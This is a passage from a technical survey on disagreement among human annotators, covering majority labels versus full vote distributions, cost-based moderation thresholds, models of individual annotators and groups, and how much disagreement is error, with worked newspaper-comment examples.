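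The extra variance keeps training from settling. Morad and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step size and under standard assumptions about the loss, training on exact probabilities converges to the best solution, while training on single labels converges only to a region around it. This region is wider when the steps are larger or the labels noisier. In their simulation, all the models approached the minimum at the same speed, but only the one trained on exact probabilities settled on it. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce the problem, so drawing single labels makes training less efficient but doesn't change the training objective.

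A second source of noise remains under all three methods because the panel is a sample of the population. With m votes, the panel's vote share has a variance of p(1 − p)/m around the population's share, p. Only more votes, or more items similar enough for the model to learn from them together, can reduce this variance.

### When majority labels are safer

Cheng and colleagues also found a reason to aggregate. When the model correctly describes how annotators vote, the variance of its estimate of the dividing line between two labels falls roughly in proportion to 1/m if it uses all m votes per item, and 1/√m if it uses only the majority label. With 25 annotators per item, it falls to about a twenty-fifth with all the votes and a fifth with majority labels. The advantage of using every vote shrinks when the labels are noisier.

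The ranking reverses when the model of the annotators is wrong, for example because it assumes that they are all equally reliable. Extra votes per item then stop helping the classifier that uses all of them, but the one that uses majority labels still improves at the slower rate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that cleaning labels has practical value when nobody can model the uncertainty correctly. A project that only needs yes-or-no answers and knows little about how its annotators behave could reasonably use majority labels.

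Both results assume that all annotators apply the same underlying rule and differ only in how noisily they apply it. That assumption fails when residents and non-residents object to different things, so the theory does not establish which method is better in that case.

### From shares to decisions

The newspaper still has to publish each comment or remove it, and the best choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that leaving a harmful comment up costs four times as much as removing a harmless one. If p is the probability that a comment is harmful, leaving it up has an expected cost of 4p and removing it an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is cheaper when

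4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2

The threshold is therefore 20%. In general it is the cost of a wrong removal divided by the sum of the two costs.

If two of five people flag a comment as harmful, the majority label is "harmless" and the comment stays up. If the newspaper instead estimates p as the 40% vote share, the expected cost is 1.6 for leaving the comment up and 0.6 for removing it, so under the cost rule the newspaper removes it. A majority label can't support this rule because it fixes the threshold at 50%.

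If annotators judge harm for themselves, the 40% share of flags estimates the proportion of readers who would find the comment harmful. If a rule fixes the answer, the newspaper instead needs the probability that the comment breaks the rule, which depends on how accurate the annotators are. If half of all comments broke the rule and each annotator were independently right 70% of the time, two flags from five annotators would imply a probability of 30%, and the comment would still be removed.

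Lowering the threshold on a model trained on majority labels doesn't have the same effect. With panels of five, such a model should output 20% when about 33% of the population finds a comment harmful, and with panels of 25, only when about 42% does. A moderator who set the threshold at 20% would unknowingly leave up many comments that the cost rule removes.

Shares also help a system decide when to refer an item to a person. If a review carries a loss of 0.4 on the same scale and always leads to the right decision, referral has the lowest expected loss whenever both 4p and 1 − p exceed 0.4. The system would then publish comments below 10%, remove those above 60% and refer the rest, including the one with two flags out of five. Basile and colleagues argue that information about disagreement is most useful in such borderline cases, and that showing uncertainty may discourage people from following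 a model's advice automatically. A referral helps less when the disagreement is about values, because the moderator's opinion is then just one more vote, unless the moderator knows something the annotators didn't or has the authority to settle the matter.

### Matching a distribution and deciding well

A model can match the label distribution closely and still make the wrong decision. Suppose 25% of readers find a comment harmful and the threshold for removal is 20%. A model that predicts 19% wrongly leaves the comment up, while one that predicts 60% correctly removes it, even though its prediction is much further from the true share.

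Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, make this objection to scores that compare distributions. They say that such scores measure calibration and not the quality of decisions, and they propose scoring the decisions directly. Each item i has a value Δᵢ, which is the reward for answering yes minus the reward for answering no. The correct answer is yes if Δᵢ is positive, and a wrong answer costs |Δᵢ|. Their normalised excess cost is

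NEC = (sum of |Δᵢ| over the items the model gets wrong) / (sum of |Δᵢ| over all items)

When an item has several votes, Δᵢ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)). A mistake on a comment with a 6 to 4 split then counts for 0.34, and a mistake on one with a 10 to 0 vote counts for 2.40, about seven times as much. On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, one model got 5.3% of the comments wrong but had an NEC of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators.

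This is a good argument against judging a model only by its distance from the distribution, but a weaker one for discarding the distribution, since these costs come from the vote shares. With the newspaper's four-to-one costs, Δ would be 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, so calculating it would again require p.

A close match between predicted and actual shares also limits the loss from wrong decisions. The wrong choice adds a loss of 5 · |p − 0.2| compared with the right one. The model makes the wrong choice only if p and its predicted share q are on opposite sides of 0.2, which means |p − 0.2| is at most |p − q|. The added loss is therefore at most 5 · |p − q|. For the model that predicted 19%, the limit is 0.30 and the actual added loss is 0.25. If the two kinds of error have other losses, the sum of those losses replaces the 5. A model with nearly correct shares will make nearly optimal decisions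 at any threshold, but a mediocre match guarantees little.

In Kang and Mussmann's experiments, the two kinds of score mostly ranked models alike. NEC had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and 0.85 to 0.89 with the cross-entropy loss. Its correlation with the plain error rate was higher, at 0.95 to 0.98.

Giving costly items more weight in training produced no consistent gain. It lowered NEC from 4.2% to 3.6% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% on photographs of plants, and left it at 1.8% on the comments. The standard models in this comparison were trained on majority labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on distributions leads to better decisions.

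The choice of costs can matter much more than these small differences. On the comments, NEC had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with a score based on F₂, which penalises missed toxic comments more than false alarms. A newspaper that worries most about missed harm could pick a poor model if it based its costs on the vote split, where a comment with two flags out of five counts as harmless. Kang and Mussmann recommend replacing or supplementing the vote-based costs when better information about the consequences is available.

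### Minority views

Basile and colleagues also give a moral reason for keeping the votes. They argue that using a majority label endorses the largest group's opinion and presents it as objective. They want to give a voice to people with minority views and to those who feel intimidated in group discussions. They add that the real experts may be in the minority on difficult items.

A majority label can even be a poor match for the judgements of most of the people who produced it. Basile and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. In a study of emotion recognition, annotators agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. The radiology figure doesn't show that the majority was wrong, because radiologists who each made occasional independent mistakes would also sometimes disagree with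 an accurate majority.

Keeping the distribution preserves a minority's votes in the training target. If 20% of the population finds a comment harmful, a model trained on shares should output 20%, while one trained on the majority labels of five-person panels should output 6%. The distribution also changes gradually with the make-up of the panel. Putting fewer residents on the panel reversed the majority label of the bus-line comment, but under a 20% threshold the comment would be removed with either panel.

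Whether minority votes affect a model's decisions depends on the decision rule. With a threshold of 50%, a model that has learned the distribution perfectly makes the same decisions as a majority vote of the whole population. Even a threshold of 20% won't help a group that makes up one annotator in twenty, because its unanimous objection adds only five percentage points. Protecting such a group requires a different panel, more weight for its votes or a separate rule.

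Kang and Mussmann warn that if their method gives little weight to errors on contested items, a company could use it to excuse poor performance on comments that affect marginalised groups, which often have few members among the annotators. They recommend recruiting a diverse panel, reporting its make-up and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on items about particular groups.

### What a few votes can't show

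Most datasets have only a handful of votes per item, so each distribution is a rough estimate. With five votes and a true share of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 · 0.6 / 5), or about 22 percentage points. A comment that only 15% of readers find harmful would get at least two flags from five annotators about one time in six, in which case the cost rule would wrongly remove it. Reducing the standard error to 10 points takes 24 votes, and 5 points takes 96.

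A model trained on thousands of comments can estimate how annotators would split on a comment more accurately than that comment's five votes can, because it combines evidence from similar comments. But the model is still difficult to test against such small panels. Even if it correctly predicted that 40% of annotators would apply a label, sampling error alone would make the share in a five-vote panel differ from that prediction by an average of 17 points.

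*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review of research on teacher and student models, describes a trade-off between variance and bias. Probabilities are steadier targets than single labels, but they help only if they are close to the true probabilities, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best. The same reasoning applies to a panel's vote shares, so collecting more votes from the wrong people doesn't remove the bias.

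A label distribution doesn't record who holds which view, so a project can't adjust it for a different readership. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of residents and non-residents, and 40% of the panel flags each of two comments. For the first comment, 40% of each group object. For the second, 80% of residents object and no non-residents do. The two comments have identical distributions, so any threshold treats them the same way. If residents make up 90% of a page's readers, the share who object would still be 40% for the first comment but 72% for the second. If residents make up 10%, the share for the second would be 8%, which is low enough to leave it up. To calculate these shares, a project needs votes that are still linked to the people who cast them, or a model that predicts each group's judgements separately.

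## Modelling individual annotators and groups

Suppose the newspaper receives two more comments. One mocks the estate's residents, and the other mocks the people in the big houses across the park. All five residents flag the first comment and none flag the second. The five non-residents do the opposite. Both label distributions are 50/50, so a model trained on distributions should output 0.5 for each comment. An annotator-level model could learn that the two groups object to different comments.

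### A separate output for each annotator

The simplest way to predict each person's votes is to train one classifier per annotator, but this multiplies the training time, and each classifier sees only a fraction of the data. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead used one shared text encoder with a small output layer, or head, for each annotator. The encoder, a language model called BERT, turns a comment into a vector h of 768 numbers. Annotator j's head multiplies this vector by its own weights Wⱼ and adds its own constants bⱼ. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

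P(label | comment, annotator j) = softmax(Wⱼh + bⱼ)

The loss for a comment is the sum of the cross-entropies for the annotators who labelled it. If only R1 and N4 labelled a comment, training on it updates their two heads and the encoder that all the heads share, but not the other heads. To produce a single label, the system takes the majority of all the heads' predictions.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the method on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators labelled for hate speech, and on six emotions in Reddit posts labelled by 82 annotators. On all seven tasks, it predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. The spread of the heads' predictions also matched the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, so it could help a moderator choose which comments to review.

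One reason to expect such gains is that majority labels can contradict each other. If different panels judge two posts that contain the same phrase, one panel may call its post hateful and the other may not, even though every annotator is consistent. A model trained on the majority labels gets conflicting examples, while each head is trained on one person's consistent judgements.

The weakness of this design is that it has to learn many parameters for each annotator. With two possible labels, each annotator's head has 2 · 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters. The Gab annotators gave an average of 4,807 labels each, but many crowd workers give only a few dozen.

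### Annotator embeddings

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate heads with embeddings. Each annotator j has an embedding eⱼ, a vector that starts out random and is trained to represent how j labels. The model adds eⱼ to the comment's vector and passes the sum through one shared output layer. The loss has two additional terms. One keeps the embeddings small, so that the prediction for someone with few labels stays close to the shared one. The other pulls two annotators' embeddings together when they give a comment the same label and pushes them apart when their labels differ.

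The comparison used 9,814 tweets that 819 crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not, with an average of 60 labels per worker. The main measure was F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies it wrongly. Averaged over annotators, F1 was 69.7 with embeddings, 66.8 for a model trained on majority labels and 61.9 with separate heads. When all the labels were pooled, which gave prolific annotators more weight, separate heads scored 74.2, above the majority model's 72.0 but below the 77.4 for embeddings. Separate heads therefore predicted the labels of prolific annotators much better than those of occasional ones. The gap in accuracy between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and the rest was 0.14 with separate heads and 0.06 with embeddings.

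Xu and Jurgens call this kind of sharing partial pooling, because it lies between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. They conclude that the most successful methods use it. Clustering is another form of partial pooling. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a system groups annotators who tend to agree and learns one set of predictions per cluster. This system outperformed both majority-label training and individual models. Such a system could find the two camps in the newspaper's data without information about where the annotators live.

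Adding an embedding to the text has a drawback that separate heads avoid. If the output layer is a single linear step, the scores are

W(h + eⱼ) + b = Wh + b + Weⱼ

The last term is the same for every comment, so it can make annotator j stricter or more lenient but can't make j object to different things. For the two mocking comments, the gap between residents and non-residents runs in opposite directions. A model that must use the same gap for both does best with no gap, and predicts 0.5 for everyone. Separate heads can handle this case because each head has its own weights for a comment's features.

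### Strictness, taste and the aggregated label

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested two kinds of adjustment for individual annotators on 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators. For each of five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, the annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the opposing vice or neither. One model added three constants per annotator to a shared classifier, 69 in all, so it could represent only each annotator's general tendency to favour some labels. A second model gave each annotator separate weights for 256 features of the tweet.

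On individual votes, the average F1 was 62.6 without information about the annotator, 66.8 with the constants and 72.8 with separate weights. Replacing the constants with how often each annotator used each label worked about as well, so the constants captured little more than those frequencies. The further gain from separate weights suggests that annotators also differed in which tweets they found moral or immoral. However, some annotators had labelled different topics, so part of the gain may come from the topics rather than the annotators.

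The model with separate weights was the best at predicting individual votes but the worst at predicting the aggregated label. Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to produce one label per tweet. On these labels, the model with constants did about as well as one trained directly on aggregated labels, but the model with separate weights did substantially worse. They attribute its poor performance to gaps in the data. Some groups of annotators never labelled the same tweets, so the average includes predictions of how people would judge tweets unlike any they had labelled.

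The comparison also involves two different panels, because each aggregated label came from three to eight people, usually three or four, whereas the prediction covered all 23. Even a perfect model of all 23 would sometimes contradict the majority of the few who voted. The result is therefore a reason for caution about averaging over all annotators when only a few labelled each item, and weaker evidence of a general conflict between the two goals. Mokhberian and colleagues found no such conflict. On the offensive tweets, their embedding model scored 79.7 on majority labels, compared with 78.6 for the model trained on those labels.

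### Choosing a jury

Even if a model can predict how every annotator would rate a comment, someone has to decide whose ratings count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the person who deploys the system decides this by specifying a jury, for example six women and six men, or particular individuals. The system fills each seat with a randomly drawn annotator who fits the description, predicts how each juror would rate the comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of their averages. The predictions come from a model that combines a text encoder with techniques from recommender systems, which predict how a particular viewer would rate a film.

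The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. The newspaper could then see how many residents would have to leave the jury to change the verdict on the bus-line comment.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings with a mean absolute error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. For aggregated ratings, the errors were 0.27 and 0.41.

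The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications are better, because there is no neutral standard for judging which jury is right. A jury also can't include views that are missing from the dataset. A group can fill at most 100% of the seats, so if the share of non-binary people rose 31.5-fold, they made up at most 3.2% of the original annotators. A jury may therefore have to fill many seats with the predicted votes of a few people.

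### Prompting with a person's earlier labels

A large language model can imitate an annotator without being trained on that person's labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model ten items with one annotator's labels and asked it to predict that annotator's label for a new item. They repeated this for each annotator and counted the predicted labels to get a label distribution.

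They compared two ways of choosing the ten examples. One picks texts similar to the new item while avoiding near-duplicates. The other picks examples whose labels occur in roughly the same proportions as in the annotator's full record. The differences were small. With GPT-4o, matching the annotator's label proportions was slightly better for rating sarcasm, and choosing similar texts was slightly better for detecting irony.

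The models reproduced some annotators' individual habits. In one dataset, four people rated how closely two questions matched in meaning, from −5 to 5. One annotator often used 0 where the others gave negative scores. The models reproduced this pattern for that annotator and never predicted 0 for two others who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement about texts that look straightforward. For example, one post reminisced about old Indian coins, and someone replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, but the models often predicted that everyone would agree on items like this.

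### The 2025 shared task

The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* tested many of these methods on the same data. Fifteen teams entered at least one of its two tasks. In the first, a system predicted the label distribution for each item, and in the second, it received an annotator's identifier and predicted that person's label. The table shows the results of the second task. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance from the correct rating, as a fraction of the scale. The baseline always predicts the most frequent label.

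| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Baseline error | Overall winner | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference between sentences, three labels | 500 | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The winner, Opt-ICL, used a language model trained first on more than 40 other datasets whose annotators disagreed, and then on each competition dataset. Its prompts contained as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. Ignatev and colleagues' system came second. Twinhter, which came third, was a BERT-based model trained on pairs of texts and annotators. It was the best system on the two datasets with only four annotators.

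All three of these systems first predicted individual votes, then built their label distributions from those votes. This suggests that modelling individuals also helps to predict the distribution, but the evidence is weaker than the overall ranking makes it look. Teams that skipped a dataset received the random-guessing score for it, which favoured teams that entered every dataset. On the irony dataset, a system that used no information about annotators tied with Opt-ICL for first place in predicting distributions.

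Irony was also the hardest case for predicting individuals. Only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the baseline, and its error was just 0.027 lower. Ignatev and colleagues' system, with an error of 0.300, was statistically tied with the baseline at 0.316. The two other language models they tested, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, did worse than the baseline, which they attribute to the models' weak support for some of the nine languages. All three of their models date from 2024.

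The organisers suggest that individual irony judgements were hard to predict because there were so many annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186), yet Opt-ICL reduced the error there by a third. The irony data's several languages, or less consistent judgements of irony, may have mattered more.

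Every annotator in the test data had also labelled training items, so the competition measured how well systems predict new votes from annotators who were already in the training data. A newspaper, however, has no votes from most of its readers.

### Whose votes are predictable

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets with yes-or-no or rating labels to test whether the algorithms do worse for people who often disagree with others, or for people who give few labels. An annotator's disagreement score was the average share of a text's other annotators who labelled it differently. The sparsity score was the share of texts that the annotator did not label.

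They then fitted a regression. In simplified form, the error for annotator a in a given dataset under a given algorithm is

error = average for that dataset and algorithm + 0.025 · D + 0.001 · S + adjustment for the number of test votes

D and S are the annotator's disagreement and sparsity, measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The error is the mean squared error divided by the squared range of the scale, so on a five-point scale (range 4), an increase of 0.025 is 0.4 squared points. The 95% confidence interval was 0.016 to 0.033 for the disagreement effect and −0.001 to 0.003 for the sparsity effect, which was not significant.

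Annotator-level models are still less accurate for annotators who often disagree with the majority, but the gap is probably smaller than for a model trained on majority labels. On the offensive tweets, Mokhberian and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between the quarter of annotators least like the majority and everyone else was 0.14 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.07 for both kinds of annotator-level model.

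The regression can't show why dissenters are harder to predict. Some may click at random, which makes them unpredictable under any model. Others may hold a consistent minority view, which should be predictable from enough votes, but the model may have few like-minded annotators to borrow information from. Both kinds of annotator can have the same disagreement score, yet they need opposite treatment. Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. That suits prescriptive labelling, but in a descriptive dataset it could remove the differences the model is meant to learn.

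The finding on sparsity seems to conflict with Mokhberian and colleagues' poor results from separate heads for people with few labels. But Lowmanstone and colleagues gave annotators with more test votes more weight in the regression, so those with only a handful of labels had little influence on it. Their result better supports the claim that a prolific annotator's last few hundred labels add little than the claim that five labels are as good as 500.

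### When the text is the difficulty

Annotator-level models depend on annotators being consistent, and hard tasks can make them inconsistent. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied how people connect two sentences when no word such as "because" or "whereas" marks the relation. About ten crowd workers had labelled each pair by choosing a connective to go between the sentences.

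With five broad categories, a model with annotator embeddings predicted 84% of individual labels correctly, compared with 46% for the top choice of a model trained on label distributions. With 17 finer categories, these figures fell to 44% and 29%, and separate heads predicted only 10%. The embedding model was now also worse at predicting the distribution, with a Manhattan distance from the true distribution of 1.19, compared with 0.88 for the model trained on distributions and 1.13 for one trained on majority labels.

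To find out why people disagreed, Yung and colleagues examined 300 labels that three workers had given to the same 100 items. Of these, 35% matched at least one other worker's label, and 31% differed because the passage was ambiguous. Another 15% differed because subtle cues or complicated sentences made the passage hard to process. They judged 11% to be errors and traced 8% to the design of the task. The ambiguous cases included some personal preferences, such as favouring one of two reasonable labels, but nothing resembling the clash of interests between residents and non-residents.

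The embedding model learned steady preferences well. For example, it correctly predicted when one worker would choose their favoured label, "comparison". It did badly with two workers who often chose "no relation", seemingly to avoid deciding on difficult passages. With 17 categories, the model predicted 25% of labels correctly for workers who often departed from the majority and 44% for those who usually agreed with it. Accuracy did not noticeably depend on how many labels a worker had given, even though the more prolific half averaged 540 training items and the other half 93. Yung and colleagues recommend predicting the label distribution when a task has many categories and annotators' behaviour is this erratic.

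### Demographics or past behaviour

A model can learn about an annotator from traits such as age and nationality or from the annotator's earlier labels. Teams in the 2025 competition got conflicting results when they removed one kind of information at a time. Earlier labels produced large gains for Opt-ICL, while demographics had a negligible effect. Demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, did improve the McMaster team's smaller fine-tuned model. NLP-ResTeam found that a description of an annotator's labelling style often worked better than demographics, but the best choice depended on the evaluation measure.

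Part of the conflict may come from how models use demographic information. If only one annotator in a dataset is a 34-year-old Irish student, that description identifies the annotator, and the model can use it to memorise how that person labels. Xu and Jurgens report two findings by Orlikowski and colleagues that fit this explanation. In 2023, they found that modelling demographic groups explicitly brought limited gains. In 2025, they found that language models fine-tuned with demographic information appeared to rely more on signals specific to each annotator than on patterns that hold across a group.

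Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) built *PERSEVAL*, a benchmark that tests models on annotators who are not in the training data, so a model cannot rely on recognising individuals it has already seen. They prompted two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, in three ways. The first prompt contained only the text. The second asked the model to answer as someone with one of the annotator's traits, and the final label was the majority vote across those traits. The third included five examples of the annotator's own labels and no demographics. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

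| Dataset | Llama: text only | Llama: traits | Llama: own labels | Mixtral: text only | Mixtral: traits | Mixtral: own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.487 | 0.507 | 0.553 |
| Offensive posts about Brexit | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.344 | 0.448 |
| Hate speech | 0.593 | 0.515 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.632 |
| Chatbot safety | 0.290 | 0.298 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.306 |

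A person's own labels worked better than traits in six of the eight comparisons. In three, traits gave a lower score than the text-only prompt. The largest drop, Llama's fall to 0.330, comes from a dataset with only six annotators.

Traits can still help. When Lo and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on the chatbot-safety data, traits alone raised F1 for new people from 0.340 to 0.400. An identifier and a few of each person's own labels, without traits, raised it to 0.434. Whether a trait helps also depends on the task. Nationality was informative for irony, in a dataset built to compare five English-speaking countries. Overall, the evidence favours using people's past labels where a project can obtain them. Demographics are a fallback and need testing on each new task.

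### Stereotypes, privacy and newcomers

Predicting a person's judgement from a group average can turn into stereotyping. A model given only the fact that R5 lives on the estate will wrongly predict that R5 objects to the bus-line comment. Xu and Jurgens describe inferring an individual's judgement from the group's as an ecological fallacy. They also warn that a model with little data on a minority may reproduce stereotypes of the people it was supposed to represent.

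Jury learning reduces this risk by predicting individuals and using group membership only to fill seats. Partial pooling reduces it by giving a person's own votes more weight as they accumulate. Suppose a model treats the residents' average of 80% as if it were worth five votes. If R5 has flagged one of ten similar comments, the estimate for R5 is

(5 · 0.8 + 1) / (5 + 10) = 0.33

If R5 had cast no votes, the estimate would be 0.8, so the stereotype is strongest for the people the model has the least information about.

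A related worry is that some perspectives shouldn't guide a system at all. Lo and colleagues give the example of white supremacists' views on hate speech, which may be worth studying, although a filter based on them would be harmful. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated, malicious minority could gain more influence over a model like theirs than over one that mostly follows prolific annotators. Keeping individual votes makes it possible to exclude such annotators, but someone has to take responsibility for doing so.

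Privacy is a harder problem, because the data that work best are a record of someone's opinions. Leaving out demographics doesn't solve it. For example, the constants that Ren and colleagues learned for each annotator show who tends to see harm in a tweet and who tends to see no moral content. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that predictions for people who withhold ratings are unlikely to be much worse. Their evidence is correlational, because they didn't remove anyone's data to measure the effect, but it is a reason for projects to ask each person for fewer labels.

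Heads and embeddings don't exist for anyone outside the training data. If a new reader hasn't labelled anything, the newspaper can use the average prediction for all annotators, but then every such reader gets the same distribution. Adding a few labels from each new reader to the training data doesn't reliably help either. When Lo and colleagues did this with their fine-tuned model, without traits, F1 rose clearly on chatbot safety, barely changed on two other datasets and fell on irony and the Brexit posts. Prompting with a person's own labels needs no retraining, and it raised F1 for new people in six of the eight comparisons in the table. But it still requires examples from every reader whose judgement the newspaper wants to predict, including readers from groups missing from its dataset.

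## How much disagreement is error

Whether to use the majority label or the full set of votes depends largely on how much of the disagreement is error, and researchers can rarely tell this from the votes alone.

### Four parts of a rating

A rating can be written as a sum of four parts:

rating = item value + annotator's tendency + annotator's reading of the item + momentary error

The item value is the average rating that the whole population would give. The tendency is how strict or lenient an annotator is across all items. The reading is how far the annotator's settled view of this item differs from what the item value and the tendency predict. Momentary error is whatever would change if the same person rated the item again, such as the effect of a slip of the mouse.

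Suppose R1 and N1 rate the comment that mocks the estate and the one that mocks the big houses across the park. The table shows their ratings and two possible outcomes if the newspaper asks them again a few weeks later.

| Annotator | Target of the comment | Round 1 | Round 2, if readings caused the split | Round 2, if error caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The estate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| R1 | The big houses | 2 | 2 | 3 |
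| N1 | The estate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| N1 | The big houses | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In round 1, both comments and both annotators average 3, so item values and tendencies explain none of the differences. Every rating is one point above or below 3, which could be a reading, because each annotator minds mockery of their own side, or chance. The round 1 ratings would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which it is. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation. It has one observation for each combination of conditions, so its most specific interaction cannot be separated from residual error.

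The two cases differ in round 2. If readings caused the split, each rating differs from the value predicted by the annotator and comment averages by one point, in the same direction as in round 1, so the product of the two differences averages 1. If error caused it, every round 2 rating matches its prediction exactly, so the product averages 0. With many annotators and items, this average product estimates the variance of the readings. Half the mean squared change between rounds estimates the variance of momentary error.

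A second round separates stable from unstable differences, but this does not quite separate judgement from error. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who lacks medical knowledge and twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, which is a stable mistake. Someone who sees two good readings of an ambiguous sentence may choose a different one each time without making a mistake.

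### Asking the same people twice

Few projects run this check. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. They then ran the check on 50 high-disagreement items from each of four English datasets. Sixteen crowd workers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own label 74.2% of the time.

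This figure is most useful next to how often people disagree with each other. Suppose annotators i and k would call a comment offensive with probabilities pᵢ and pₖ on any given occasion. They disagree with each other with probability pᵢ(1 − pₖ) + pₖ(1 − pᵢ). Annotator i gives two different answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and likewise for k. Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreements from the disagreement between them leaves

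(pᵢ − pₖ)²

People therefore disagree with others more than with themselves only to the extent that they differ in stable ways. With more than two labels, this gap is half the sum of the squared differences between two people's probabilities of choosing each label. The table applies this formula to Abercrombie and colleagues' agreement rates.

| Task | Disagreed with another person | Disagreed with themselves | Difference (points) |
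|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 |
| Does an expression refer to anything? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 |
| All four tasks | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 |

On these items, about three quarters of the disagreement between two people (25.8 of 33.3 points) would be expected if the same person answered twice. Stable differences between people were largest for inference between sentences, which researchers often treat as objective, and much smaller for offensiveness.

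The study was small, and 14 of the 30 people who started it did not finish. It also used only items that had already divided annotators, so the proportions may not hold for a whole dataset. Workers who remembered their first answers would look more consistent than they were, which would make the stable share too large.

Carelessness does not explain all of the instability either. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if annotators often disagree with each other but rarely change their own labels, and ambiguous or difficult if they often do both. Two researchers tested this by sorting the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their categories did not predict the annotators' agreement rates.

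Other studies have found similar or lower consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had called one answer only slightly better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two answers were showed more consistency, with repeated ratings differing by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. These rates aren't directly comparable, because consistency tends to fall as the time between judgements grows, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how long to wait.

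One person's consistency can also vary between parts of the same task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, doing this three times over periods of weeks to months. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented the categories. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later, so the changes were not simply random. Because the study had only one expert, it can't show how common this is.

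A second round of annotation can also change the standard annotators apply. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Each annotator's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.678) than with their own earlier ones. Scores changed most for the texts with the largest initial disagreements. Some of this change is to be expected when a project rescores texts with extreme disagreements, since unusually large errors are unlikely to recur.

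### Asking for reasons

Annotators' explanations can show whether a label was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as implication, contradiction or neither. They could choose several labels for a pair and wrote a sentence to explain each one. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 anonymised explanations made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

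By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or 14.7%, were errors. Yung and colleagues judged a similar share, 11%, to be errors in their study of discourse relations. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator misread the cents as dollars, thought the first sentence implied the second, and later rejected that explanation. Another chose "contradiction" and also rejected it later, although two of the other three annotators found it reasonable.

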